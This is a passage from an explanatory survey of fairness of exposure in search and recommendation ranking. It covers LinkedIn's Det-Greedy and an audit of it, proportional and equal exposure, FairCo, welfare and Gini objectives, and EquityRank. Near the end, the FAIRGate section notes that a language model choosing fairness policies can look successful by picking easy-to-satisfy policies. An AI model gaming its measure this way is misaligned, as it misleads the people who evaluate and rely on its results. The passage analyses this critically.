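LinkedIn used Det-Greedy in Recruiter, its search tool for employers. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), LinkedIn's matching algorithms considered how likely people were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter, and so referred more men, who often look for new jobs more aggressively. The original ranking therefore did not necessarily reflect prejudice among recruiters. Men may in fact have been more likely to reply, but that does not mean they would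 do the job better.

For each search, LinkedIn set the target at the mix of men and women among all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If 30% of those candidates were women, women should make up about 30% of the first page and of the results up to each later cut-off. In 2018, the company tested the method for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the adjusted rankings.

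| Measure | Original ranking | With Det-Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | No significant change |
| Messages with a positive reply | – | No significant change |

MinSkew is the logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share, for whichever group does worse. With natural logarithms, as in Geyik and colleagues' definition, −0.259 means that this group had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means 99%. (Their worked example seems to use base-10 logarithms, which would make the starting figure 55%.)

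After the test, LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide. Geyik and colleagues preferred to adjust finished rankings because the same component could work with any scoring model, including later versions. They also found the rule easier to explain to recruiters than one based on statistical tests.

The test is good evidence that a large site can apply the rule without driving recruiters away. It is weaker evidence about fairness to candidates, because Geyik and colleagues did not report whether women received more messages or jobs. Sühr and colleagues later tested Det-Greedy's effect on hiring choices. LinkedIn had to infer candidates' gender and use it in the ranking, which may raise legal problems.

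### Whether LinkedIn still uses the rule

LinkedIn's later policy gives the rule a smaller role. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) set a default standard they call equal AI treatment, which for job candidates means group-wise calibration. They acknowledge that this standard may only maintain the status quo.

They class adjusting a list to match the pool as "product equity", a separate category of decisions about the whole product. They argue that engineers who build models often lack the context to make such choices, and that a fairness adjustment inside a model may go wrong as the model changes. This category also includes a "diversity nudge", which tells recruiters that a search has produced few women and suggests broader criteria. The framework does not state whether Det-Greedy was still running.

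In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran 78 searches from New York and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their own manual labels in 95% of cases. In nearly all searches for specific jobs, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, but the shortfall had almost disappeared by about the 75th place.

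Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still made some adjustment for gender, because the disparity shrank further down the list. This is weak evidence, since a group's share of a list approaches its share of the pool as the list includes more of the pool. In six of the eight searches with the most complete data, the pool had fewer than 170 candidates, so the first 100 places included most of them. The disparity would therefore have shrunk considerably even without any adjustment.

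The shortage at the top is more informative because a list that follows Det-Greedy never falls a full person short of a group's target. Any consistent shortage of women on the first page should therefore be no larger than rounding would explain. Behzad and colleagues allowed for rounding and still found a shortfall. Either LinkedIn no longer applied Det-Greedy as published, or it balanced a wider pool than the auditors could see. The second is possible because the auditors used a cheaper version of Recruiter, which shows only people within three steps of the user's own network. They also saw no diversity nudges in their searches.

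The audit also found that when the team repeated searches over five days, women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 or 50 places. A rule for single lists would not detect this difference, because a site could meet its minimum every day with different women in the places, while individual women had less time near the top.

### Equal numbers without equal exposure

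A group can have its full share of places and still get less attention. In Singh and Joachims' example of six applicants, the three men score slightly higher than the three women. With a target of 50%, Det-Greedy alternates men and women, starting with a man. This lowers DCG by only about 0.2%, but the women still get 25% less exposure on average than the men, compared with 45% less when ranked by score.

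Rounding causes the remaining 25%. The first place has no minimum, so it goes to the highest-scoring man, and each woman then comes directly below a man. Alternating which group comes first would give men and women equal average exposure, but a rule that only sets numbers for each list does not require this.

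## The view that exposure should be proportional to relevance

Det-Greedy leaves the women with 25% less exposure because it counts places without accounting for how much attention each place gets. Other researchers would divide the attention itself. They accept that applicants with better scores should get more of it, but they don't think a slightly better score should bring much more. Among the six applicants, the women's average score is 3.8% lower than the men's, so under proportional exposure they would get 3.8% less exposure, instead of the 45% less they get when the site sorts by score.

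Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, take the principle from work on equity in psychology and economics, which holds that people's rewards should be proportional to what they contribute. Raj and Ekstrand give the example that a group supplying 10% of the relevance should get about 10% of the exposure.

The main argument is that sorting itself creates inequality. In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, Singh and Joachims (2019) argue that the ranking itself greatly amplifies any bias employers may have.

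Another argument for proportional exposure is based on free speech. Many people who want search engines to be neutral mean that they should rank by relevance and nothing else. Singh and Joachims ask in their 2018 paper whether that requires sorting results by relevance. On the news site where 49% of readers want the left-leaning articles, sorting gives those articles 35% of the exposure. Giving them 49% would also be based on relevance alone, and would match readers' preferences more closely. Morik and colleagues expect sorting to drive the left-leaning readers away. But if the site could tell the two kinds of reader apart, it could show each reader their preferred articles first, and exposure would be almost equal without a fairness rule. The argument is therefore strongest where everyone sees the same list.

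Finally, users sometimes treat search results as a sample of the world. Someone who searches for pictures of CEOs may assume that the share of women in the results matches the share among real CEOs. Sorting the results by score can make the two shares differ, even if every score is right.

### A lottery over rankings

No single list can give six applicants exposure in proportion to their scores, so the site has to vary the list and work out how often to show each order. There are 720 ways to order six applicants, and more than two billion billion ways to order 20.

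Singh and Joachims avoid searching through all these orders. They describe the lottery by a matrix of placement probabilities, where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that applicant *i* appears in place *j*. For six applicants, the matrix has only 36 entries. Each row must add up to 1, because every applicant appears somewhere, and so must each column, because someone fills every place. The site then looks for the matrix with the highest average DCG:

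maximise the sum over all *i* and *j* of *u*(*i*) × P(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

Here *u*(*i*) is the applicant's relevance and *v*(*j*) is the attention weight of the place. An applicant's exposure is also a weighted sum of these probabilities, so a rule about exposure becomes one more linear equation. Maximising a linear quantity under linear equations is a linear program, which existing software solves exactly.

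Singh and Joachims write three rules in this form. Let E be a group's mean exposure, U its mean relevance and C its mean number of expected clicks:

- equal exposure: E(men) = E(women)
- proportional exposure: E(men)/U(men) = E(women)/U(women)
- proportional clicks: C(men)/U(men) = C(women)/U(women)

For the third rule, they assume that a user who looks at an item and finds it relevant will click on it, so an item's expected clicks equal its exposure times its relevance. They call the three rules demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Raj and Ekstrand object to the name "disparate treatment" because the exposure a system gives to providers is itself an impact.

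The site still has to turn the matrix into lists. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any such matrix is a weighted average of fixed rankings, and 26 rankings are always enough for six applicants. The site draws one of these rankings at random, using the weights as probabilities. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list again.

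### Solving the example of the six applicants

With the original scores of 0.80 to 0.75, this matrix satisfies proportional exposure at the lowest cost in DCG:

| Applicant | Score | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Place 6 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.80 | 57% | 43% | – | – | – | – | 0.84 |
| Woman | 0.77 | 43% | 57% | – | – | – | – | 0.79 |
| Man | 0.79 | – | – | 57% | 43% | – | – | 0.47 |
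| Woman | 0.76 | – | – | 43% | 57% | – | – | 0.46 |
| Man | 0.78 | – | – | – | – | 57% | 43% | 0.37 |
| Woman | 0.75 | – | – | – | – | 43% | 57% | 0.37 |

A mixture of two rankings is enough to make exposure proportional to relevance. Men and women alternate in both, with a man first in 57% of lists and a woman first in 43%. Other mixtures satisfy the rule with the same loss in ranking quality, and Singh and Joachims' software found one with three rankings.

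The other two rules give similar results.

| Rule | Women's exposure compared with men's | DCG | Loss of DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by score | 45% less | 2.581 | – |
| Proportional exposure | 3.8% less | 2.571 | 0.40% |
| Proportional clicks | 0.1% less | 2.570 | 0.43% |
| Equal exposure | Equal | 2.570 | 0.43% |

Singh and Joachims report that equal exposure lowers DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, also a loss of about 0.4%. Their totals are higher mainly because they use natural logarithms. Their DCG values fit scores of 0.82 to 0.77, although the paper prints 0.81 to 0.76.

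Proportional clicks is almost the same as equal exposure. People who see an item are more likely to click on it if it is relevant, so two groups with equal exposure get clicks roughly in proportion to their relevance. Proportional clicks gives much less weight to a difference in scores than proportional exposure does, although its name suggests a slightly stricter form of the same rule.

The loss in DCG from equal exposure is small here only because the scores are close. Singh and Joachims also consider a case where the women score 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. The rule then produces the same alternating lists as before, but DCG falls by 21%.

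Proportional exposure takes such differences into account, but sometimes no ranking can satisfy it. With three men and three women, the men can get at most 1.82 times the women's exposure, which happens when they always hold the top three places. If the men's scores average 0.79 and the women's average less than about 0.44, the women get more than their proportional share even in the last three places. Adding candidates from neither group can solve this, because it creates more places that get little attention.

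In a small test with news articles from two sources, equal exposure moved the second source's best article from fifth place to first or second. Proportional exposure changed very little, because the sorted list was already nearly proportional.

### A constraint is a new term in the objective

A fairness rule of this kind looks like a limit on what the system may do while it pursues its usual goal. Mathematically, it also amounts to a change in the goal. For equal exposure, the site could drop the constraint and instead maximise

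DCG − *λ* × (men's mean exposure − women's mean exposure)

The number *λ*, known as a Lagrange multiplier, sets how much DCG to deduct for each unit of inequality. Each group has three members, so the extra term lowers every man's score by *λ*/3 and raises every woman's by the same amount. With *λ* at 0.045, the men's scores become 0.785, 0.775 and 0.765, and so do the women's. Each man now ties with the woman who has the same rank within her group, so the site can show either of them first. If *λ* were slightly lower, the man would come first in every pair, and if it were slightly higher, the woman would.

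Equal exposure therefore has the same effect as giving every woman a bonus of 0.03 and breaking the ties evenly. Proportional exposure needs the same bonus but breaks the ties in the men's favour 57% of the time.

This equivalence lets engineers build fairness into the training of a model. In their 2019 paper, Singh and Joachims train a system to maximise average user value minus *λ* times a measure of unfairness. They choose *λ* first and then check how much unfairness remains. For individual providers, the measure compares each pair in which *i* is at least as relevant as *j*:

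unfairness = average over pairs of max(0, exposure(*i*)/merit(*i*) − exposure(*j*)/merit(*j*))

The measure counts only cases where the better provider gets more than a proportional share, which avoids rules that no ranking can satisfy. The model builds its lists randomly, drawing the first item with a probability that rises with the item's score, then drawing the next from those that remain.

Later work follows the same pattern. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) penalises the squared gap between groups. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) does the same for equal exposure, with a weight that sets how much fairness counts relative to ranking quality.

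### Amortised fairness

The lottery makes exposure fair on average, but chance can still favour someone over a short period. It also handles one search at a time, while a provider may appear in many different ones. Biega and colleagues instead keep a running account of the attention each provider has received and deserved. A series of rankings is fair if this ratio is the same for everyone:

total attention received(*i*) / total relevance(*i*)

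One way to measure unfairness starts by scaling attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 in every list. Total unfairness is the sum, over all providers, of the absolute difference between the attention each has received and the relevance each has accumulated.

Suppose hosts A and B have relevance of 0.6 and 0.4, and guests look only at the first place. If the site puts A first in the first list, A has received 1 unit of exposure and deserved 0.6, while B has received 0 and deserved 0.4, for a total unfairness of 0.8. Putting B first would make the total 1.2, so A goes first. In the second list, B goes first because that lowers the total to 0.4, while putting A first again would raise it to 1.6. A, B and A go first in the next three lists. After five lists, A has been first three times and B twice, and the unfairness is zero.

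The site can also set a minimum quality for each list, measured as the list's DCG divided by the DCG of the sorted list. In the version of DCG that Biega and colleagues use, putting B first gives a quality of 62%. With a minimum of 80%, B would never come first, and the unfairness would grow with every list. A minimum of 100% still lets the site rotate providers with equal scores.

Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings from Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance and repeating each ranking 20,000 times. Always sorting by rating made unfairness grow steadily. When the method had no minimum ranking quality to meet and all attention went to the first place, unfairness fell almost to zero each time every listing had had a turn at the top. Many listings had tied ratings, so the first rounds of rotation didn't make the rankings any worse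 for guests.

However, a host may wait a long time for a turn at the top. Boston had 3,944 listings, and a host who needs bookings this month gains little from first place in the four-thousandth search. The team saw a related problem on the question site StackExchange, where each person who wrote answers appeared in few rankings, so the system needed longer to even out their exposure.

### Expected exposure

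Tracking exposure across different searches has another weakness. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) that a system may make up for an item's missed exposure in the wrong search. A programmer whose profile has had too little exposure might be shown to employers who need a database specialist. They therefore judge each search separately, on the principle that items with the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure.

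To find the target, they imagine an ideal system that always puts higher grades first and shuffles the items within each grade. If users' attention is multiplied by *γ* at each step down the list, and *m* items are relevant while the rest are not, the target for each relevant item is

target exposure = (1 − *γ*^*m*) / (*m* × (1 − *γ*))

With four suitable applicants and attention that halves at each place, the target is 0.47 for each of them. A fixed list would give them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The system's error is the sum of squared differences between actual and target exposure, which splits into three parts:

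error = sum of exposure² − 2 × sum of (exposure × target) + a constant

The first part measures how unevenly the system spreads attention, and the second measures how much attention goes to relevant items. Randomly shuffling all the items does well on the first and badly on the second, while a fixed sorted list does the reverse.

Diaz and colleagues trained a neural network directly on this error, using a search dataset with 10,000 queries. It scored 3.9% higher than the same network with conventional training on a measure that combines both parts. They also trained for equal exposure among three groups of web pages, defined by how many links pointed to each page, which raised the combined score from 0.112 to 0.178. Web pages grouped by links are a distant substitute for people grouped by gender or race, so these results mainly show that the training works.

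Expected exposure is not proportional to relevance, however. It gives candidates with the same grade equal exposure, but ranks everyone with a higher grade above everyone with a lower one. The result therefore depends on how finely employers grade. If they grade the three men "excellent" and the three women "good", the target gives each man 0.71 and each woman 0.39, and the 45% gap returns. If they grade all six "suitable", everyone gets 0.55.

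### FairCo

The methods so far need good relevance scores from the start. Morik and colleagues designed FairCo for a site that is still learning them from clicks. It works like a thermostat, which heats more strongly the further a room is below the set temperature. For each new user, the system sorts by

relevance estimate(*d*) + *λ* × shortfall of *d*'s group

A group's shortfall is the total, over all past lists, of how far its exposure per unit of relevance fell below that of the best-treated group. The best-treated group has a shortfall of zero and gets no bonus.

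In the example of the six applicants, with exact scores and *λ* at 0.01, the value that worked well in the team's experiments, each sorted list adds 0.38 to the women's shortfall, which raises their scores by 0.0038. By the fourth list, the best woman has passed the third man. From the seventh, men and women alternate with a man on top, and in the thirteenth a woman comes first. After that, women are first in about 43% of lists, as in the linear program. The total shortfall stays near 3, so the average per list falls to 0.03 after 100 lists and 0.003 after 1,000.

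Morik and colleagues prove that average unfairness always shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of lists once the estimates have settled. The proof assumes that exposure is scarce enough for the rule to be achievable. Because FairCo estimates relevance with inverse propensity weighting, an early run of clicks does not decide the outcome. In a simulation where as many as 400 right-leaning readers arrived before anyone else, FairCo was the only method tested that kept unfairness low, and it reduced DCG only slightly. It also worked with simulated users and 100 films from five production companies. But aiming for proportional clicks sometimes made exposure less proportional, so a site has to choose which of the two to prioritize.

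FairCo is also much cheaper to run. Yang, Xu and Ai (2023), in *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking*, note that the linear program has a variable for every pair of item and place, which means a million variables for 1,000 items. Biega and colleagues handle large sites by considering only 100 candidates at a time. Yang and colleagues propose another saving for sites that know their users in advance, such as a shop preparing marketing emails. They fill the first place in everyone's list before moving to the second, which leaves more good matches for the top. A site can also reserve only part of its exposure for fairness:

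minimum exposure(*d*) = *α* × total exposure × relevance(*d*) / total relevance

With *α* at 0.5, every item gets at least half of its proportional share.

Yang and colleagues argue that unfair exposure eventually hurts users too, because neglected providers leave. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies services that match people with each other, suggests that proportional exposure may not be the way to keep providers, because people may still leave if their fair share is too small for their needs. A site that wants to keep providers could measure what makes them stay and aim for that directly.

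### Whether the size of a lead should matter

Even if everyone agreed on the scores, equity theory would not determine what exposure should be proportional to. Singh and Joachims allow merit to be relevance, its square or its square root, depending on the application. For the hosts with relevance of 0.6 and 0.4, these choices would give A 60%, 69% or 55% of the attention.

Some of the same researchers later moved away from proportionality. In their 2021 work on uncertainty, Singh and colleagues use only the order of people's merit, not how much they differ. They justify sharing exposure only by uncertainty about merit, so if a site knew everyone's merit exactly, they would consider ranking people by merit fair, however small the differences.

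Someone who finds it unfair that, among the six applicants, the one scored 0.80 gets so much more exposure than the one scored 0.77 may simply doubt that the scores are that precise. If we knew exactly who would do the job best, that applicant would have a good claim to come first. Proportionality is more convincing for news or music, where a score of 0.49 means that 49% of the audience wants the item, and most of those people will miss it if it is always ranked second.

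### When prejudice lowers the scores

The main weakness of proportional exposure is that it treats the scores as a measure of what providers deserve. If prejudice among three employers in a hundred explains the women's lower scores, the two groups have the same latent relevance and should have the same exposure. Proportional exposure gives the women 0.76/0.79, or 96.2%, of the men's exposure. It reduces the gap from 45% to 3.8% but treats the remaining gap as deserved.

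That is a large improvement, but only because the prejudice lowers all the women's scores by a small amount.

| Reduction in women's scores | Women's exposure gap, sorted | With proportional exposure | With equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 45% | 3.8% | None |
| 10% | 45% | 10% | None |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | None |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | None |

In the last row, no ranking can satisfy the proportional rule, and the site gets closest by putting all the men on top. Sorting does most of its harm when prejudice is slight. Proportional exposure removes that harm but hardly helps when prejudice is strong.

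The women may also lose clicks twice to the same bias. In the earlier example of two equally appealing artists, a tenth of the listeners who would click on B refuse because she is a woman. Her relevance estimate, after correction for position, is therefore 0.9, so she gets 10% less exposure than A. Listeners who see her still refuse at the same rate, which leaves her with 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of A's clicks. Her share of all clicks is 45%, much better than the 36% she gets when a site sorts by the corrected estimates, but below the 47% she would get with equal attention. Proportional clicks would give the artists equal exposure, so B would lose only the clicks of listeners who refuse her.

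The outcome is worse if the site doesn't correct clicks for position. Suppose it starts with equal exposure and sets each month's exposure in proportion to the previous month's clicks. B's exposure falls to 90% of A's, then 81%, 73% and 66%, and by the sixth month she is always ranked second.

Singh and Joachims found a similar problem in a 2019 experiment with artificial data. Relevance depended equally on two features, but the system always received a zero for one of them when an item belonged to the minority group. When they estimated relevance from these features and applied proportional exposure to the estimates, putting more weight on fairness made the rankings less fair.

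Defenders reply that dividing attention and estimating merit are separate tasks. Singh, Yadav and colleagues, in *Fair Ranking with Biased Data*, a set of lecture slides, treat position bias and stereotypes as problems in estimating merit, and proportional exposure as a way to divide attention. On this view, a site should correct its scores as well as it can and then avoid magnifying the remaining errors. This is a good reason to prefer proportional exposure to sorting, since a 1% error then lowers a provider's exposure by about 1%. But separating the tasks works only if the site can estimate how much prejudice has lowered the scores.

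In the 2019 experiment, Singh and Joachims put the fairness term into training instead of adjusting the finished scores, and the model learned to rely less on the corrupted feature. This is somewhat encouraging, but the training data recorded the minority items' true relevance. A job site has no such data if its only record of merit is which candidates employers chose.

The other reply is that these methods don't require a site to use the scores. The same linear program can impose equal exposure. Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention when a site suspects bias and cannot confidently correct it, and Diaz and colleagues accept that a different target may be more suitable where grades are biased against an under-represented group. The survey *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) still presents equal and proportional exposure as alternatives for the developer to choose between.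 For the six applicants, equal exposure gives the women back the 0.03 that the prejudiced employers took away. If the 0.03 was a real difference in their work, equal exposure gives them slightly more attention than their relevance warrants, and it lowers DCG for employers by 0.03% more than the proportional rule does.

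## The view that the least-seen providers should count for more

Another approach treats exposure as a scarce good and gives priority to the providers who have the least of it. To decide which providers have the strongest claim, it needs neither the relevance scores used in proportional exposure nor the group membership used in equal exposure for groups. Do and Usunier (2023), in *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, take two principles from the economics of fair division. A site should make any change that helps someone and harms nobody, and otherwise it should favour those who are worst off. They argue that one more view matters more to someone with ten views than to someone with ten million.

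The approach is most attractive where prejudice is hard to measure. A woman whose scores are too low will usually get too little exposure, so giving priority to the least-seen providers can help her even if nobody knows her gender or how much prejudice has lowered her scores. The site also doesn't have to decide how much exposure a given score deserves. Saito and Joachims (2022) argue in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* that any formula for this is hard to defend.

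### Two artists and two listeners

An example from Saito and Joachims can be applied to a music site with two artists and two listeners. Listener 1 has an 80% chance of liking artist A and a 30% chance of liking artist B. For listener 2, the chances are 50% and 40%. Suppose each listener visits once and looks only at the first artist listed, so the artists share two units of exposure.

Total exposure is 2 whoever gets it, so it can't help the site choose. The site can instead apply a concave function, which rises more slowly as exposure grows, to each artist's exposure and add up the results. With a square root, an artist's first unit of exposure adds 1 to the sum and the second adds only 0.41.

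| Who comes first | A's exposure | B's exposure | Total exposure | Sum of square roots | Value to listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for both listeners | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| A for listener 1, B for listener 2 40% of the time | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| A for listener 1, B for listener 2 80% of the time | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 1.22 |
| A for listener 1, B for listener 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
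| A coin toss for each listener | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The value to listeners is the sum of their chances of liking the artist they see first. Showing B to listener 2 reduces this value only slightly, because listener 2 likes the artists almost equally. Tossing a coin for each listener gives the artists the same exposure but reduces the value three times as much.

### A welfare function for users and providers

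Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, combine the interests of users and providers in one objective:

welfare = (1 − *λ*) × sum over users of *f*(value of the user's list) + *λ* × sum over providers of *g*(provider's exposure)

The value of a list is the relevance of its items weighted by attention, as in DCG. A provider's exposure is the total attention its items get across all users' lists. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much providers count relative to users. The functions *f* and *g* are concave, and the site chooses how strongly they curve. If *g* is a square root, an extra view counts 1,000 times as much for an artist with ten views as for one with ten million. If *g* is a logarithm, it counts a million times as much. A concave *f* likewise gives more weight to users who already get poor recommendations, so that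 the loss in relevance from helping providers doesn't fall mostly on them.

Suppose the music site uses a square root for artists and simply adds up the listeners' values. Welfare is then highest when B comes first for listener 2 about 40% of the time if *λ* is 0.2, and about 80% of the time if *λ* is 0.5.

Relevance scores still affect the result through the users' part of the formula. Suppose that, without prejudice, listener 2 would have a 50% chance of liking each of A and B. With both scores at 0.5, B would always come first for listener 2 and get one unit of exposure. The prejudiced score of 0.4 cuts this to 0.4 units when *λ* is 0.2, and to 0.8 units when *λ* is 0.5. Sorting by score would give B no exposure. The welfare function therefore softens the effect of prejudice, but how much depends on the *λ* that the site chooses.

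### Lorenz curves and Gini weights

Economists can often compare two distributions without choosing a concave function. They rank people from worst off to best off and plot the running total of what each has, which gives a generalised Lorenz curve. If B has 0.4 units of exposure and A has 1.6, the curve passes through 0.4 and 2. If A has all 2 units, it passes through 0 and 2. The first distribution is better by this test because its curve is higher at one point and never lower.

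Do and colleagues call a way of ranking Lorenz-efficient if no alternative improves the curve for users or providers without making the other curve worse at some point. They prove that maximising their welfare function always gives a Lorenz-efficient ranking when *f* and *g* are both strictly concave. But many ways of ranking can be Lorenz-efficient. In the example, always showing B to listener 2 gives the listeners values of 0.8 and 0.4, while the coin tosses give them 0.55 and 0.45. The first option has a higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off listener. The listeners' curves for the two options cross, so the site has to decide whether the total or the worse-off listener matters more.

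The Gini index measures inequality as a single number, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person in a large population has everything. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that during the US election, exposure among accounts that X recommended to people who did not follow them had an average Gini index above 0.45. This indicates considerable inequality, but it does not show whether readers preferred the accounts that got more exposure.

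Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, turn the index into an objective. They sort providers from least to most exposure and give the least-seen the largest weight:

provider welfare = *w*₁ × smallest exposure + *w*₂ × next smallest + … + *w*ₘ × largest

The weights start at 1 and never rise. If they fall in equal steps, maximising this sum is the same as minimising the Gini index of exposure, because total exposure is fixed. A site can also put most of the weight on the bottom 10% or 25%. Do and Usunier prove that a site can produce any Lorenz-efficient ranking by choosing the right weights, which isn't always possible with the simpler power functions in the 2021 paper.

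This flexibility can come with abrupt changes in exposure. With weights of 1 and 0.5 in the two-artist example, B gets no exposure if *λ* is below one sixth and the same exposure as A if *λ* is above it. The square root shifts exposure gradually. With thousands of artists, each jump would matter less to the overall result but could still matter a lot to the artists involved.

In tests on music and film data, Do and Usunier's method gave users better lists than the other methods at the same Gini index, which is unsurprising because it was the only one that optimised the index directly. In the 2021 tests with Last.fm data, the welfare function did best when the Gini index was 0.5 or lower. When the team measured inequality by the standard deviation instead, a method that directly penalised the standard deviation did best. Neither result shows which kind of inequality a site should care about.

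A better argument for welfare functions over measures of inequality is that a site can reduce inequality by making the best-off worse off without helping anyone. When only exposure counts, any exposure one provider loses goes to another, so this problem doesn't arise. But on a dating site, people benefit both from the recommendations they get and from appearing in other people's, and the total benefit can fall. Do and colleagues prove that in some such cases, insisting on equality leaves everyone with nothing. Their welfare function avoids this outcome, but giving extreme priority to the worst-off can still greatly reduce the total benefit. In a test that recommended friends to 13,000 Twitter users, it more than doubled the benefit to the bottom 10% but cut the total by over 60%.

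### Solving for all users at once

An ordinary recommender can sort each user's list separately. A welfare function makes this impossible, because the value of showing B to listener 2 depends on how often other listeners have seen B. With 15,000 users and 15,000 items, a full solution would have more than three trillion placement probabilities.

Do and colleagues found a shortcut that starts with lists sorted by relevance. It calculates how much welfare would rise if each provider had slightly more exposure, adds a corresponding bonus to each provider's scores, sorts every list again and mixes the new lists with the old ones. Repeating these steps brings the lists closer to the best solution. Each round needs only one sort per user, but the site has to process all its users together.

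In 2022, Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, in *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure*, adapted this method for users who arrive one at a time. Their algorithm, called Offr, ranks the items for each new arrival by

(worth of a better list to this user) × relevance(*d*) + (worth of more exposure to *d*)

Both weights are slopes of the concave functions, so they are larger for users who have had poor lists and providers who have had little exposure. The algorithm sorts by this score, shows the list and updates its running averages. It never has to pick lists at random, because the changing bonuses vary the lists.

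For the two artists, with *λ* at 0.2, the score is equivalent to relevance plus 0.125 divided by the square root of the artist's average exposure. When A has 1.6 units and B has 0.4, their bonuses are about 0.10 and 0.20. The difference of 0.10 offsets listener 2's preference for A. If B's exposure falls, B comes first on listener 2's next visit, and if it rises, A does. Listener 1 prefers A by 0.50, so A stays first for listener 1.

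Usunier and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the welfare their algorithm achieves and the best possible welfare shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The algorithm needs about as much computation as ordinary sorting. It stores little more than one number for each user and one for each item, rather than one for every user-item pair.

The test of Offr used 15,000 Last.fm listeners, 15,000 artists and lists of 40. After an average of ten visits per listener, the balance between listeners and artists was close to what it was after 1,000 visits. With the same amount of computing, Offr came closer to the best solution than the older all-at-once method for the first 1,000 rounds, but the older method eventually overtook it.

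FairCo's bonuses keep growing until exposure is proportional to relevance, whereas Offr settles at the balance the site chose. When both methods were set to target proportional exposure, Offr reached it quickly but gave users worse lists at first. Gradually raising the weight on fairness avoided much of this early loss.

The tests treated users' preferences as known and unchanging, so the scores stayed fixed. On a real site, bonuses would help little-known artists get the clicks that the system learns from, which might weaken a feedback loop. The tests can't show whether this happens.

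### From exposure to what providers need

Equal exposure can still be unfair if it comes from the wrong users. Saito and Joachims describe a site that shows men for well-paid jobs and women for badly paid ones, yet gives both the same exposure. They propose measuring each provider's impact instead, for instance as the expected number of interested users who see the item. Their method maximises the product of all providers' impacts, known as Nash social welfare, or equivalently the sum of the impacts' logarithms.

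In the two-artist example, this approach puts A first for listener 1 and B first for listener 2. A's impact is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, compared with 0.65 and 0.35 if the order were random. Neither artist would have more impact in the other's positions. Proportional exposure would give B only 0.28, less than random order would. But impact depends on relevance scores, so prejudice in those scores can affect this result too.

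Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, let providers differ in what they want. A new brand may need people to notice it, while an established one may care mostly about sales. Each provider has a target gain, and the ranking is fair when everyone has achieved the same fraction of their target:

gain = exposure × (value of a view + chance of a sale × value of a sale)

Oddly, when sellers have equal targets, this formula gives less exposure to those who gain more from each view. Suppose two sellers each have a 30% chance of a sale when someone sees their product, and both value a sale at 10. If the newcomer values the view itself at 5 and the established seller values it at 1, their total gains per view are 8 and 4. With equal targets, the newcomer gets half as much exposure as the established seller, and would need a target more than twice as high to get more. Sellers would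 therefore have reason to understate how much they value views or exaggerate their targets.

The formula can also compensate for prejudice. If customers' prejudice reduces the established seller's chance of a sale from 30% to 27%, the gain from each view falls from 4 to 3.7. The seller then needs about 8% more exposure to reach the same target, whereas proportional exposure would give it less.

Tu and colleagues tested their algorithm, EquityRank, on four sets of product and business reviews. It had the lowest unfairness on three, but the choice of objective mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On reviews of musical instruments, the unfairness of another algorithm, FairCo, fell from about 4,000 to 0.29 with the new objective, and EquityRank reached 0.10. The team drew the sellers' values and targets at random, so the tests don't show that a site could find out what real sellers need.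 Tu and colleagues suggest that sites and providers could negotiate the targets, and that merchants who pay higher promotional fees might expect more. Such a rule could favour wealthy sellers over the least-seen.

### Choosing a policy for each request

Site operators may want different fairness policies for different lists. *FAIRGate* (Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher, 2026) uses a language model to choose one or more policies from a fixed set for each request. The options are to promote little-known items, balance exposure between groups of items, limit the share of a dominant group, keep the list close to the user's usual tastes, or leave the list unchanged. The model receives summary figures about the list and must state which of them justify its choice. Ordinary software then makes the changes, and a final check rejects them if they reduce relevance too much or break another limit.

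In a test on 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens, the system raised coverage of little-known films from 10.6% to 12.8%, with no loss of ranking quality compared with the original recommender. The final list satisfied the chosen policy in 60.7% of requests, compared with 9.1% when the system tried the policies in a fixed order.

That comparison overstates how well the language model did, because a system can score well by choosing policies that are easy to satisfy. The model picked the policy that validation data suggested was best in only 29% of cases, compared with 45% for the fixed order. The model made promoting little-known films its main choice in only one of the 1,000 requests. The final check rejected only 1.7% of proposed changes, and average ranking quality was the same without it. A more capable model than the small one tested, Llama 3.1 8B, might choose better. The groups in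 the test were film genres, so the results don't show how such a system would treat groups of people.

### Little-known members of favoured groups

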